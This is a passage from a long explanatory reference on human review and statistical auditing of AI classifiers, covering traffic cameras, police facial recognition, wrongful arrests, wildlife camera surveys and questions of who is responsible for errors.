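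Software that misleads reviewers when it is wrong can still help them overall. Hall (2025), writing for the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, reports on a study in which 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms. With AI, they were slightly better at ranking the examinations with cancer above the others, by about 4 per cent on the usual measure, but their sensitivity and specificity did not change. The Swedish screening trial also found more cancers with AI support. But reviewers who find more cancers overall may still be bad at catching the software's errors, and an operator who offers human review as a safeguard is promising that reviewers will catch those errors.

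### Applying the experiments to roadside cameras

In Queensland and Victoria, only about one flagged image in 20 gets through the vendor's or contractor's early checks. Officials at the last stage then accept more than 80 per cent of what reaches them. The experiments suggest that early reviewers may overlook real offences because they see mostly innocent drivers. They also suggest that the officials may accept false offences because they see mostly real ones that somebody has already approved. This is an inference from other tasks, and the published totals can't confirm it or rule it out because they count rejections, not mistakes.

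Early reviewers risk rejecting cases out of habit. Suppose the 114,000 fines issued in 2024 represent the real offences that Queensland's early reviewers caught. If they missed 10 per cent of the real offences they saw, they missed about 12,700. At the 30 per cent miss rate that Wolfe and colleagues found when targets were rarest, the number would be about 49,000.

Because of the low-prevalence effect, lowering the threshold can reduce the number of offences caught. In the invented example near the start of this reference, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 raised the number of offences flagged from 80 to 95 but cut precision from 50 to 8.7 per cent, so the operator would have to pay for about seven times as many checks. Suppose reviewers miss 7 per cent of offences when half of the flags are real. They would then confirm about 74 offences at the high threshold. If the same reviewers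 miss more than 22 per cent when real offences are rare among the flags, they would confirm fewer than 74 at the low threshold.

The number of wrong fines depends on how many false cases officials catch at the last stage. In Queensland, they rejected about 23,000 cases in 2024. The table shows how many false cases would have become fines at different detection rates, assuming every rejection was correct.

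| False cases that officials catch | False cases that become fines | Share of 114,000 fines |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1,200 | 1% |
| 90% | 2,600 | 2% |
| 75% | 7,700 | 7% |
| 50% | 23,000 | 20% |

All four rows fit the published totals equally well. The state could find out which is closest to the truth by testing its staff with cases whose answer it already knows.

People who review roadside camera pictures probably do better than the people in the experiments. They look at one cropped picture and know where a phone or belt should be, so they have less to search than someone looking for a tool in a cluttered display. Recognising a phone is also easier than recognising a stranger. At Queensland's last stage, two officials look at each case, though the benefit depends on whether the second knows what the first decided. For phones, the top rows of the table are therefore more plausible than the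 bottom one, but seatbelts worn slightly wrongly are harder to judge.

### Live facial recognition in London

The Metropolitan Police's street cameras provide some evidence about checking outside the laboratory. The force's annual report for September 2024 to September 2025 counts 3,147,436 scanned faces, 2,077 alerts and 10 false alerts. According to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), officers did not stop four of the ten people, spoke to each of the other six for less than five minutes, and arrested nobody because of a false alert. The deployments led to 962 arrests. The force later reported 12 false alerts for "last year", which is probably a slightly different period.

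The force gives its false alert rate as 0.0003 per cent, but critics could fairly put it at 0.48 per cent, about 1,500 times as high. Both figures are correct, because they divide the same ten errors by different totals. Ten errors in 3,147,436 faces is 0.0003 per cent, or about one in 315,000, which is the chance that the system wrongly flags a given passer-by. Ten errors in 2,077 alerts is 0.48 per cent, or about one in 208. An officer with an alert on the screen needs this second figure, because it measures how often alerts are wrong.

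With an error rate of one in 208, false alerts are rare, and the software has already labelled the faces a match when the officer checks them. People do badly under these conditions in the laboratory. The London officers still avoided a wrongful arrest in all ten cases, probably because they had more than two photographs to go on. They could see the person move, ask for a name and look at identity documents. Nobody stopped four of the ten people, but some of them may have walked away before anyone reached them, so we can't conclude that officers caught 40 per cent of false alerts by eye.

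The other six would have been better off if the mistakes had been caught early. Shaun Thompson, whom the cameras wrongly identified in February 2024, before the period of the report, told the BBC that his stop had been "intimidating" and "aggressive". Even a five-minute stop may feel long to the person stopped.

Eight of the ten falsely flagged people were Black. BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* quotes the force's reply that this comes from "a very small sample size" and that the imbalance is not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were Black. If half were, chance alone would put at least eight Black people among ten false alerts about 5 per cent of the time, which is borderline. If a quarter were, it would happen about once in 2,400 times. Ten cases are too few to measure the size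 of any difference, but they can be enough to show that one exists.

Even if the difference is real, it could have two causes. The software may be worse at telling Black faces apart. Or the watchlist may contain many Black faces. Face recognition tends to confuse people of the same race, age and sex, so such a list would produce more false alerts for Black passers-by even if the software were equally good at telling faces of every race apart. Better software would fix the first problem, but to fix the second, the force would have to review whom it puts on the list.

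Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that a trial by the British Transport Police, who patrol the railways, scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one alert, which was false. The false alert rate per face, 0.0003 per cent, was the same as the Metropolitan Police's, but at the Metropolitan Police's rate of correct alerts, the trial would also have produced about 217 correct ones.

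A single alert is very little evidence of how accurate the software is, although Big Brother Watch calls the trial a failure. Nobody on the watchlist may have come through the stations, or some may have and the cameras missed them. The two trials are still a useful warning for officers deciding how far to trust an alert, because the rate per face can stay the same while the chance that an alert is correct falls from over 99 per cent to zero.

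### Two wrongful arrests in the United States

Angela Lipps spent six months in jail in a case that began with a photo search, not a live camera scanning a crowd. Police had surveillance video of someone suspected of bank theft in North Dakota, and a search with Clearview AI's software returned Lipps as a match, though she lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee.

Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* summarises the claim she has since brought against the City of Fargo and a detective. Her allegations, which are not court findings, are that she had never been to North Dakota, that she did not look like the person in the video, and that the detective sought an arrest warrant without any other evidence. She also alleges that the policies of the state and the neighbouring West Fargo police, who held the software licence, forbid officers to rely on a match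 alone.

A photo search is more likely than a live watchlist to turn up an innocent lookalike, because it usually compares the suspect with many more people. Suppose one stranger in a billion looks enough like a suspect for the software to match them. A watchlist of 10,000 people would almost never contain such a person, but a collection of ten billion photographs would contain about ten. The officer also can't ask the person for identification, because the person is somewhere else. A photo search therefore needs more checking than a street alert, and all of it can be done before anyone is arrested, since nobody is about to walk out of view.

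In September 2023, a live facial recognition alert at the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, matched Jason Killinger to a man the casino had banned for falling asleep on the premises. Security staff stopped Killinger and called the police. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* says that he had several identity documents with him, including a driving licence with his photograph and a different name from the banned man's. The officer, Richard Jager, phoned his supervisor, who told him to arrest Killinger so that fingerprints could establish his identity. Jager suspected that Killinger had obtained the licence through an accomplice at the motor vehicle department.

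According to Killinger's complaint, Jager later took full responsibility in sworn testimony and accepted that such an arrest needed other evidence, but there was none. The casino has settled with Killinger. In March 2026 a judge allowed him to add the city to the lawsuit over its training practices. That ruling lets the claim proceed but doesn't decide whether the city is liable. His lawyers also allege that Reno's officers made thousands of unlawful arrests in this way, which remains unproven.

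In London, an alert gives officers a reason to find out who somebody is. Jager treated the match as proof of identity, even though the licence in his hand was better evidence. This is a clear case of automation bias. The second reviewer was his supervisor, who heard about the match and the licence from Jager over the phone and so added little.

CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* counts over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in recent years. One of those arrested was Richard Dillon, who told police he had been more than 300 miles from the crime. The police used a face match to challenge his alibi, and he was later cleared. The known cases show that officers sometimes fail to make even checks that would take a few minutes. They don't give an error rate, because nobody has published how many searches American police run or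 how many wrongly accused people never learned that software was involved.

### Ways to improve review

#### Independent double review

A second reviewer can catch false cases that the first one misses, but if both must agree before a fine goes out, they will also reject more real offences than one reviewer would. If each wrongly rejects 5 per cent of real offences, and their mistakes are unrelated, the pair will reject nearly 10 per cent.

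The benefit is also uncertain, because research findings are mixed on whether a second searcher reduces misses of rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists several remedies that Wolfe's team tried in later experiments, including having two people search together, which did not help. Separate review, as in Victoria, may work better than searching together, and an operator who already pays for two reviewers can add it at almost no extra cost by hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second.

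#### Hiding the software's answer

The software's answer is harder to hide from roadside reviewers, because they see only images that the classifier has flagged. The operator can still withhold the score and any mark on the picture until the reviewer has answered. To hide the flag itself, the operator would have to mix in unflagged images, which would add work and show reviewers more innocent drivers.

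Hiding the software's answer from reviewers also means they can't benefit from it when it is right. Participants in the study by Hua and colleagues were 13.6 percentage points more accurate with the software's help. One compromise is to record the reviewer's answer first and the software's separately, then combine the two with a fixed formula. Howard and colleagues and Hua and colleagues both cite research in which this did better than either the person or the software alone. It suits photo searches better than street alerts because reviewers have more time. It also works less well if people and software find the same faces difficult, as Mueller and colleagues say they do.

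If the reviewer does see the software's answer, it helps to show how strong the match is. Mueller and colleagues showed some participants only "match" or "mismatch" and others a similarity score. The two groups were equally accurate, but those who saw only the verdict were more inclined to answer "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs. A casino guard who sees a score just above the threshold might be more willing to believe a driving licence that contradicts the match.

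#### Planted test items

Airports in many countries insert fake threats into X-ray images of luggage. A screener who spots one learns at once that it was a test. The main purposes are training and monitoring, but planted items may also make people better at finding real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and a tenth of the displays contained a T. One condition added 50 displays to the usual 250, and participants learned after each added display whether it had contained a T. They then found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. False alarms did not increase, although they had in earlier experiments with bursts of common targets.

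The benefit came mainly from making targets seem more common, and it applied only to targets that resembled the planted ones. A roadside operator would therefore need to test early reviewers with real offences, which they may miss, and the officials at the end with convincing false cases, such as a wallet held like a phone. The test items would have to change often enough to include unusual mistakes. Someone would also have to make sure that no test item led to a fine.

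Planted items show what share of errors reviewers catch, which a rejection rate can't. If officials approve 30 of 200 planted false cases, they are missing about 15 per cent. White and colleagues proposed planted items for passport officers in 2015. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, planted items made up a sixth of the displays. At that rate, Queensland's vendor would add 540,000 checks a year, or 750 hours at five seconds each. Far fewer planted items would be enough to measure the miss rate, but nobody knows how few would still keep reviewers alert.

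#### Limits on pace

Reviewers make fewer mistakes when they slow down, but only up to a point. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, people who had seen the faces for ten seconds reached 79.8 per cent accuracy with the software's help, against 77.6 per cent for those who had seen them for two. Forcing people to wait before they answer has also failed to stop them missing rare targets. If Dewis and colleagues are right that people miss these targets because their minds wander, a slower pace might only give them more time to do so.

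Shorter sessions look more promising than a minimum time per image, which is easier to write into a contract but has weaker evidence behind it. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, cite studies in which people became considerably worse at spotting mismatched faces over a single long session. An operator could move staff between tasks every half hour or so and use planted items to find out when their attention fades.

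#### Outside corroboration

All of these remedies depend on somebody judging a picture. Corroboration means looking for evidence from outside the picture, such as a bank record, a witness or a fingerprint. It is the best protection against lookalikes, because two people who look alike are unlikely to share a fingerprint or to have been in the same town on the same day. It takes too much work for most traffic fines, which justify only a few seconds of checking, but the work is justified when a mistake could mean six months in jail.

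Checking a match against other evidence helps only if that evidence can change the outcome. Killinger had already supplied evidence of his identity, and Jager invented a conspiracy to explain it away. A useful rule would require officers to release a person whose identity documents contradict the match, unless something other than the match supports an arrest. For photo searches, a rule could require an officer applying for a warrant to state what evidence apart from the match connects the person to the crime. If Lipps's account is accurate, the Fargo detective would have had none to state.

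## Can a sample show how well the classifier works?

Reviewing the flags measures a classifier's precision but not its recall, which also depends on how many offences it missed. Suppose reviewers confirm 500 of 1,000 flags, so precision is 50 per cent. Recall is 91 per cent if the discarded images contain another 50 offences, but 9 per cent if they contain another 5,000. The reviewers' records would be the same in both cases.

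To tell these cases apart, somebody has to check a random sample of the discarded images. An auditor who picked out suspicious-looking images might find some missed offences, but could not estimate how many remained in the rest.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose an auditor checks *n* randomly chosen discards and finds no missed offences. If *p* is the true share of discards that contain an offence, each check has a 1 − *p* chance of finding nothing, and the chance of finding nothing in all *n* checks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the usual 95 per cent standard, the auditor can rule out any value of *p* that would make a clean sample less than 5 per cent likely. The largest value that remains satisfies

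(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who report that none of their patients has had a particular complication. The rule works for samples of more than about 30.

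Queensland's classifier discarded about 205.7 million assessments in 2024. If an auditor checked 3,000 of them and found no offences, the upper limit would be one miss in 1,000 discards, or 205,700 misses. If each of the 114,000 fines the state issued counts as one offence caught, the system's recall could be as low as 36 per cent. A clean sample of 3,000 could not rule out that many misses, but it would not show that they occurred.

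To show that there were at most 11,400 misses, a tenth of the number of fines, the auditor would need a sample of about 54,000 with no misses in it. Recall would then be at least 91 per cent. Checking the sample would take 75 hours at five seconds a check.

The auditor may well find some misses, even if the classifier is good. The table shows how the upper limit changes.

| Discards checked | Misses found | Upper limit on all misses in 2024 |
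|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 205,700 |
| 54,000 | 0 | 11,400 |
| 54,000 | 1 | 18,100 |
| 54,000 | 3 | 29,500 |
| 540,000 | 15 | 8,800 |

Suppose the system missed 5,700 offences, half the number that the auditor is willing to accept. A sample of 54,000 would contain 1.5 of them on average, and would contain none only about 22 per cent of the time. An operator that planned on finding no misses would therefore usually fail to show that its classifier was good enough. A sample of 540,000 would contain about 15 misses and would normally be enough. Checking it would take 750 hours, which is less than half of one full-time job.

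### Staged offences

Another way to measure recall is to stage offences and see how many the classifier finds. Auburn University's Transportation Research Institute did this in Alabama in 2025, using cameras from Acusensus, the company that developed Queensland's. The institute first ran the cameras on public roads, where reviewers could calculate the software's precision. It noted that, without control testing, nobody could establish how many offences the software had missed there.

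It therefore sent four ordinary vehicles and two commercial ones past a camera on a test track. The drivers held phones or left their seatbelts off at speeds from 45 to 75 miles per hour, by day and by night.

| | Recall on the test track | Precision on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Phone, ordinary vehicles | 83.5% | 59% |
| Phone, commercial vehicles | 70.1% | 32% |
| Unbelted, ordinary vehicles | 91.2% | 42% |
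| Unbelted, commercial vehicles | 81.9% | 29% |

On the road, reviewers confirmed 30,030 phone offences among 340,063 ordinary vehicles. If recall was the same there as on the track, the software missed about 5,900 more, or one for every 49 vehicles it did not flag. A random sample of 3,000 unflagged vehicles would have contained about 60 of these missed offences. A sample that small would be useful in Alabama but nearly useless in Queensland, where offences among unflagged vehicles are probably far rarer.

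A staged test can also count offences that nobody could see in the picture, because the staff on the test track know what the driver was doing. Acusensus's reviewers in Alabama are instructed to answer "no offence" if a driver is probably using a phone but the phone isn't visible. An auditor who followed the same rule would say the classifier was right to discard that picture. A sample of discards therefore measures how the classifier compares with a careful person looking at the same pictures.

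Staged offences may be unlike real ones, because a driver the institute has asked to hold a phone has no reason to hide it. The 352 staged phone offences in ordinary vehicles also came from only four vehicles, so they provide less information than 352 offences by different drivers would.

### Dividing up the discards

An auditor can learn more from the same amount of work by dividing the discards into groups, or strata, and sampling each separately. The groups could be based on the classifier's score, because misses are probably most common just below the threshold. Suppose that 5.7 million of Queensland's discards scored just below the threshold, that one in 500 of these contains an offence, and that the other 200 million scored much lower. A random sample of 10,000 from all the discards would include only about 277 from the higher-scoring group, and more likely than not none of those would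 contain an offence. A sample of 10,000 from the higher-scoring group alone would include about 20 that contain an offence, which would suggest about 11,400 misses in that group.

The low-scoring discards still need their own sample, since a phone at an odd angle may get a very low score. Even if a sample of 44,000 contained no misses, there could still be up to 13,600 among the 200 million.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining rule-of-three limits compounds their pessimism, so adding up the limits from many strata can give a misleadingly high total. If the auditor divides 54,000 clean checks equally among ten strata of the same size, each stratum could contain up to 11,400 misses, for a total of 114,000. But pooling all 54,000 checks limits the total to 11,400. The operator should use the separate limits to judge individual strata and the pooled limit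 to judge the whole system.

Location is another good basis for strata. *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop*, a review of 201 studies of AI for wildlife cameras, describes a comparison in which six classifiers reached 95.6 per cent accuracy at locations they had trained on and 68.7 per cent at new ones. It also describes software that recognised people with an accuracy of 52 to 97.9 per cent, depending on the site, within one region of Bavaria. An average would hide the site where the software was wrong about half the time. *Is conservation AI ready?*, which examines species identification in Colombia, lists background vegetation, infrared lighting and camera placement among the reasons a classifier's performance changes at a new location.

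Weather and season can also affect accuracy. In the Alabama trial, the software failed to find a driver in 33 per cent of detections in clear weather and 77 per cent in snow. It can't flag an offence by a driver it doesn't find. *Beyond Off-the-Shelf Models* (2026) describes software that can report accuracy for each condition separately. Its developers compared summer and winter pictures of red deer, because many of the markings that show a deer's age and sex are visible only in summer.

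Comparing groups of people requires larger samples. If a group makes up a tenth of drivers, a random sample of 54,000 discards will contain about 5,400 pictures of its members. If none of those pictures shows an offence, the upper limit for the group is one miss in 1,800, ten times as high as the limit for drivers overall. The auditor could sample more pictures of that group, but road authorities don't normally record a driver's skin colour, so somebody would first have to judge it from the photographs. A staged test avoids this because the operator can recruit the drivers it needs. The Alabama test plan varied drivers' shirt colours, and another plan could include drivers with different skin colours.

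### Repeating the test

An audit result becomes less reliable as the scenes, cameras and software change. *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop* describes a classifier that looked for animals at watering sites in Texas. On daytime pictures from 2017, it found 87 per cent of the animals and wrongly flagged 4 per cent of the empty images. On pictures taken at the same sites in 2019, it found 81 per cent and wrongly flagged 22 per cent. Once the ecologists had noticed the problem, retraining the classifier on newer pictures fixed it.

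Each repeat of the audit needs a full-sized sample, because the required size depends on how many items the classifier discards for each offence it catches, not on how long the cameras have been running. Queensland's classifier discards about 1,800 assessments for each fine. Victoria's discards about 142 vehicles for each fine, so a sample of about 4,300 with no missed offences would be enough to show that misses were at most a tenth of the fines. According to the Victorian Government's *Distracted driver and seatbelt detection cameras*, the cameras captured 19,583 offences in the first three months of 2026. If the ratio has stayed the same, Victoria could check each quarter to this standard in about six hours of work, although a good classifier would again often need a larger sample to pass.

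Between audits, the operator can watch for problems by tracking figures that need no human labels, such as the share of vehicles the classifier flags. In Alabama, the share of occupants recorded as "driver not found" ranged from about 6 to 15 per cent across deployments. A sudden rise at one site might mean a dirty lens or a badly aimed camera.

Precision alone is a poor guide to whether a classifier has got worse. After Acusensus updated the seatbelt software on one Alabama trailer, precision for ordinary vehicles rose from 34.7 to 49.9 per cent. The new software may have been better, or it may have stopped flagging difficult cases and started missing more offences. The operator can find out which by running the old and new versions on the same set of pictures with known answers. This test won't detect changes on the roads, so the operator still needs new samples.

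An operator also needs to know which version of the software it is testing. In March 2024, Victoria's justice department approved a change to its classifier, and Jenoptik, the contractor, tried it on two cameras. VAGO found that the department had no records of what happened after May and could not be certain which version the cameras used between then and December 2025, when it approved a new one for all of them. If recall had fallen during that time, the department would have struggled to tell whether the software was the cause. VAGO did approve of the department having another company test software changes, since this separates the testing from the contractor that operates the software.

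### When the auditors are wrong

All these sample sizes assume that auditors recognise every offence the classifier missed. They probably won't, because people often overlook rare targets, and an auditor of Queensland's discards might see one offence in 18,000 pictures. If auditors overlook 30 per cent, as people did in the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, the classifier could have missed up to 16,300 offences, instead of 11,400, when auditors find none in a sample of 54,000. The operator would need about 77,000 checks to bring that limit back to 11,400. The operator could measure how many offences auditors overlook by planting known ones in the sample.

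Auditors who see offences that aren't there would distort the result much more. Suppose the classifier missed nothing, but auditors wrongly called one innocent picture in 1,000 an offence. They would report 54 misses in their sample of 54,000, which would suggest that Queensland had missed 205,700 offences. This is easy to prevent, because a second person only has to check those 54 pictures. In Alabama, the university and Acusensus both reviewed some of the same output and compared their answers.

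### When the output is a total

If a camera system wrongly fines one driver and misses an offence by another, the number of fines is still correct, but that doesn't help the first driver. In a wildlife survey, a correct total may be good enough, because ecologists usually want to know how many animals live in an area, not whether a particular picture shows a wallaby.

A total can also be accurate when the classifier misses many cases, if somebody knows how many. If a classifier flags 1,000 pictures with a precision of 80 per cent, then 800 of them are correct. If its recall is 60 per cent, those 800 are 60 per cent of the true cases, so there are about 1,333 true cases altogether. An ecologist can estimate both rates from random samples and correct the count without finding the 533 missing pictures.

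In *Confidence Thresholds*, Anschau, Denman and colleagues (2026) tested whether ecologists could estimate a wallaby population without checking any images. They used cameras at 33 sites on King Island, Tasmania, and counted two wallaby species together. Three people spent about two weeks reviewing the software's results for 118,663 images. The software was right 94 per cent of the time overall, but on average it found only 54 per cent of the wallabies at each site.

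The researchers then used a statistical model that requires only a record of whether each camera filmed any wallabies in a given week. The software can miss most of the wallabies in a week without affecting the estimate, as long as it detects one. The model estimated 142 wallabies from the reviewed data and 148 from the unreviewed data at a threshold of 0.75. At that threshold, the software missed the wallabies entirely in 24 of the 162 camera-weeks that had any, and reported wallabies in 4 of the 32 that had none.

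The population estimate fell from 241 with no threshold to 181 at 0.5 and 117 at 0.8. Using no threshold gave the most correct camera-weeks, 174 out of 194 compared with 166 at 0.75, but the worst population estimate. Its errors included 15 camera-weeks in which the classifier reported wallabies that weren't there, and these distorted the estimate more than the weeks when it missed wallabies at 0.75.

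Anschau and colleagues knew that 0.75 was the right choice only because people had reviewed everything. Even the reviewed estimate was uncertain, with a 95 per cent range from 63 to 254, and all four automated estimates fall within that range. The close match at 0.75 may therefore be partly luck. The researchers also suggest a quicker kind of review, in which people look at each week's pictures only until they confirm one wallaby, so they would go through all the pictures only for weeks without any.

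Results from other surveys are mixed. *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop* describes a comparison covering 1,227 cameras in three regions, in which fully automated estimates of how many sites a species occupied were close to estimates from expert labels, except for rare species and lookalikes. It also describes a study of three desert species in which the software labelled 82 to 96 per cent of images correctly, but the automated estimates ranged from 33 per cent too low to 166 per cent too high. When the software only removed empty images and people checked the rest, the results matched full double review and took 97.7 per cent less labour.

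Removing empty images is safe only if the software recognises the animals. In a study of snakes in the Everglades, also covered by the review, software removed 94.5 per cent of the blank images but found only 17 per cent of the images with a snake, while people found 96 per cent. Judged only by the time it saved, the software would have looked successful.

### Correcting a machine count

Prediction-powered inference is a method that combines machine labels for every item with human labels for a random sample. It takes the average of the machine's answers and corrects it by the average difference between the human and machine answers:

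estimate = average machine count for all items + average of (human count − machine count) for the sampled items

Suppose a fishery has video of 1,000 hauls and wants to know how many undersized fish the crews threw back. A classifier counts an average of 40 per haul. Reviewers watch 50 randomly chosen hauls and count an average of five more than the classifier did in the same hauls. The estimate is therefore 45 per haul, or 45,000 in total.

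The reviewers could also have multiplied their own average by 1,000, without using the classifier, but that estimate would be less precise. Hauls vary a lot, and the 50 they watched might contain unusually many fish. If the true counts have a standard deviation of 30, this estimate would have a margin of error of about 8,000 fish. The differences between human and machine counts vary less, because the classifier also counts more fish in a big haul. If those differences have a standard deviation of 8, using the classifier reduces the margin to about 2,200. To match that without the classifier, reviewers would have to watch about 425 hauls.

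The correction doesn't require the classifier to be accurate. If it misses a third of the fish, the sampled hauls will show that on average. But a bad classifier makes the differences between its counts and the human counts more variable, which widens the margin of error, and the fishery may then do better to use the human counts alone. The method requires a random sample and reliable reviewers. If a skipper knew which hauls the reviewers would watch, he could throw back fish only during the others.

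A sample is less useful for rare catches. If reviewers watch 100 of the 1,000 hauls and see no turtles, up to about 30 hauls could still have contained one. The corrected total also can't justify a penalty for any one vessel. The classifier undercounts by five fish per haul on average, but it may have overcounted in the haul that put a skipper over the limit, so somebody must watch that haul.

*Improving ecological inference and uncertainty quantification from camera trap data* (Cohen, Schliep and colleagues, 2026) takes a related approach to studying how the health of deer in North Carolina depends on their surroundings. Ecologists rate a deer's health from 1 (bony) to 5 (plump). The study's software rated 104,464 images in about 40 minutes, a task that would have taken a person over five months. Only 92 of those images also had a human rating.

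The statistical model treats each deer's true condition as unknown, and both the human rating and the software's scores as imperfect evidence of it. Unlike simple prediction-powered inference, it accounts for some human raters being more accurate than others. But it relies on assumptions about how the scores relate to a deer's true condition, and 92 human ratings are too few to test those assumptions very thoroughly.

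Cohen and colleagues also warn against the common practice of discarding images with low confidence scores. If the software gives thin deer lower scores, removing those images will make the herd look healthier than it is. Prediction-powered inference would have the same problem if the human-checked sample left out those images.

### Auditing images that the law protects

Victoria's privacy rules appear to allow an audit of the images the classifier rejects. The justice department and Jenoptik must normally delete an image within 24 hours if the classifier rejects it, and within 30 days if a later stage does, but images needed for monitoring can be kept for up to six months. According to VAGO, the department already has a procedure for retrieving images from the cameras and checking the classifier's accuracy.

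In 2025 the department kept some of those images for more than six months. It told VAGO that it had needed them to answer a request from a separate VAGO audit of fines revenue, and that it had not known it could decline. It has since deleted them. VAGO also found that the procedure lets the department keep images indefinitely if it uses them to improve the classifier, which breaches the regulations.

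The six-month limit leaves enough time to check a sample of discards. The camera could keep a random sample when it deletes the rest, and the department could delete the sample once two people had checked it. For the period that VAGO examined, a sample of 4,300 pictures would have been about one in every 6,000 discards. The loss of privacy would be small compared with that from the existing human review, which covers pictures of 147 in every 1,000 vehicles.

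The limit causes more trouble for tests of drift, because the department needs pictures more than six months old to compare this year's software with last year's on the same pictures. It could use photographs of staged offences, which volunteers can agree to let it keep. These would not include every kind of real offence, but the department could add new ones whenever an audit found a type of miss that the set did not cover.

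### Using a second classifier as a checker

A second classifier, unlike human reviewers, could check all 205.7 million images that Queensland discarded. An operator could then discard only the images that both classifiers reject. *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop* reports that one wildlife reserve automated about four-fifths of its labelling under a similar rule, which discards an image only when the models agree.

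The rule for combining two classifiers affects which errors they make. The software in the wallaby study adds the scores of two models and divides by two. If only one model finds a wallaby, the final score can't exceed 0.5, so a threshold of 0.75 keeps only wallabies that both models found. That reduces false positives but increases misses, whereas an operator who uses a second classifier to check discards needs it to reduce misses.

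The second classifier catches more of the first one's misses if the two make different mistakes. Suppose there are 1,000 offences and each classifier misses 200. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second will catch 160 of the first one's misses, and the pair will miss 40. But both may have trouble with the same pictures, such as those of a dark belt against a dark shirt. If both miss the same 150 offences for this reason, and their other mistakes are unrelated, the pair will miss 153.

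Comparing the two classifiers' results won't reveal the problem. Each finds 800 offences, and 753 of these are the same, so the second classifier finds 94 per cent of what the first one finds. An auditor who assumed that it finds 94 per cent of all offences would estimate a total of about 850. Together the classifiers find 847, so the auditor would think that only three were missing.

The two models in the wallaby study were a large and a medium version of the same design, trained on the same pictures, so they were likely to make many of the same mistakes. A classifier from another company, trained on other pictures, would probably share fewer of those mistakes, but it would still be working from the same image of a dark belt. Images that only one classifier flags are still good candidates for human review. To find the other 150 offences, a person would have to check a random sample of the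 images that both classifiers discard.

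## Who answers when the system underperforms?

An audit can show that a classifier misses offences or flags the wrong people, but it can't settle who should answer for those errors. This is difficult partly because people use "responsible" to mean at least four things: causing a failure, being to blame for it, owing compensation to the people it harmed, and having the duty to fix the system.

Different parties can be responsible in each sense. Suppose a driver is holding a wallet, a classifier flags it as a phone, and a hurried reviewer agrees. The classifier and the reviewer together caused the fine. If the reviewer had only two seconds for each picture, the manager who set that pace probably deserves more of the blame. The state owes the driver a refund because it has the money, and the vendor has to retrain the classifier because nobody else can. If the operator only disciplines the reviewer,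 the driver still has no refund and the classifier is just as likely to flag the next wallet as a phone.

### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that when a machine learns its behaviour, there may be nobody to blame for what it does. People deserve blame only for things they could control, and control requires some knowledge of what the machine will do. A programmer who writes a rule can work out its consequences, but the developer of a neural network can't, because training sets the numbers that determine its behaviour. The operator usually knows even less. Matthias thinks that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

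The gap is narrower for footage screening than this suggests. Nobody in Queensland can predict which photograph the classifier will get wrong next, but the vendor knows that its staff will reject about 95 per cent of the flags. An operator that issues 1,000 fines knowing that about 50 will be wrong has chosen to fine about 50 innocent people, even though it can't name them. Not knowing about a particular error excuses only someone who has tried to find out the error rate. Matthias's argument still applies to errors that nobody had reason to test for, such as mistakes on the first pictures of an object that did not exist when the developer trained the classifier.

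*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a different danger, that blame falls on the nearest person even if that person had little control. The term compares the person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Much of the blame went to the control room operators, although a light on the control panel had suggested that a valve was closed when it was stuck open.

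A reviewer is in a moral crumple zone if the organisation blames them for an error they had no fair chance to catch. To have a fair chance, they need to know that the classifier can make this kind of error, and they need an image that shows it, enough time to look, and the authority to overrule the classifier.

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) reply to Matthias that there are several responsibility gaps, with different causes. The table applies their distinctions to footage screening and adds its own illustrative examples and remedies.

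| Gap | What is missing | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone it would be fair to blame | A careful reviewer approves a misleading picture | Compensation that does not depend on blame |
| Moral accountability | Anyone who can explain the decision to the person affected | A driver asks about a fine and receives only a score | A reviewer who records a reason |
| Public accountability | An official who can explain the system to the public | A minister cannot give the error rates | Independent audits and published results |
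| Active responsibility | Anyone who sees preventing failures as their job | Nobody checks whether a software update has increased misses | A named person with the power to suspend the system |

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that AI creates a new problem and that the gaps can be closed, but they doubt that one technical or legal fix could close all four. An explanation of the classifier's scores might help a driver understand a fine, but it would not give anyone the job of testing the next update. Separating the gaps also makes the culpability gap less alarming, because it may not matter much that nobody deserved punishment if the driver gets a refund, an explanation and a better system.

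### Reviewers and the Osorio ruling

The central question in an American lawsuit over an arrest in Kentucky is how far a reviewer must answer for trusting a classifier. *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, an article on the Argentine legal news site Diario Judicial, sets out the facts. In August 2024, a man tried to cash a suspicious cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. Ryan Kilmer, a local detective, ran a still from the bank's camera through face-recognition software. It returned a police photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio and a Facebook profile under another name, and Kilmer concluded that both showed the suspect. Pictures in the court file show that Osorio and the suspect were both Black men with facial hair, but their heads, haircuts, features and complexions differed.

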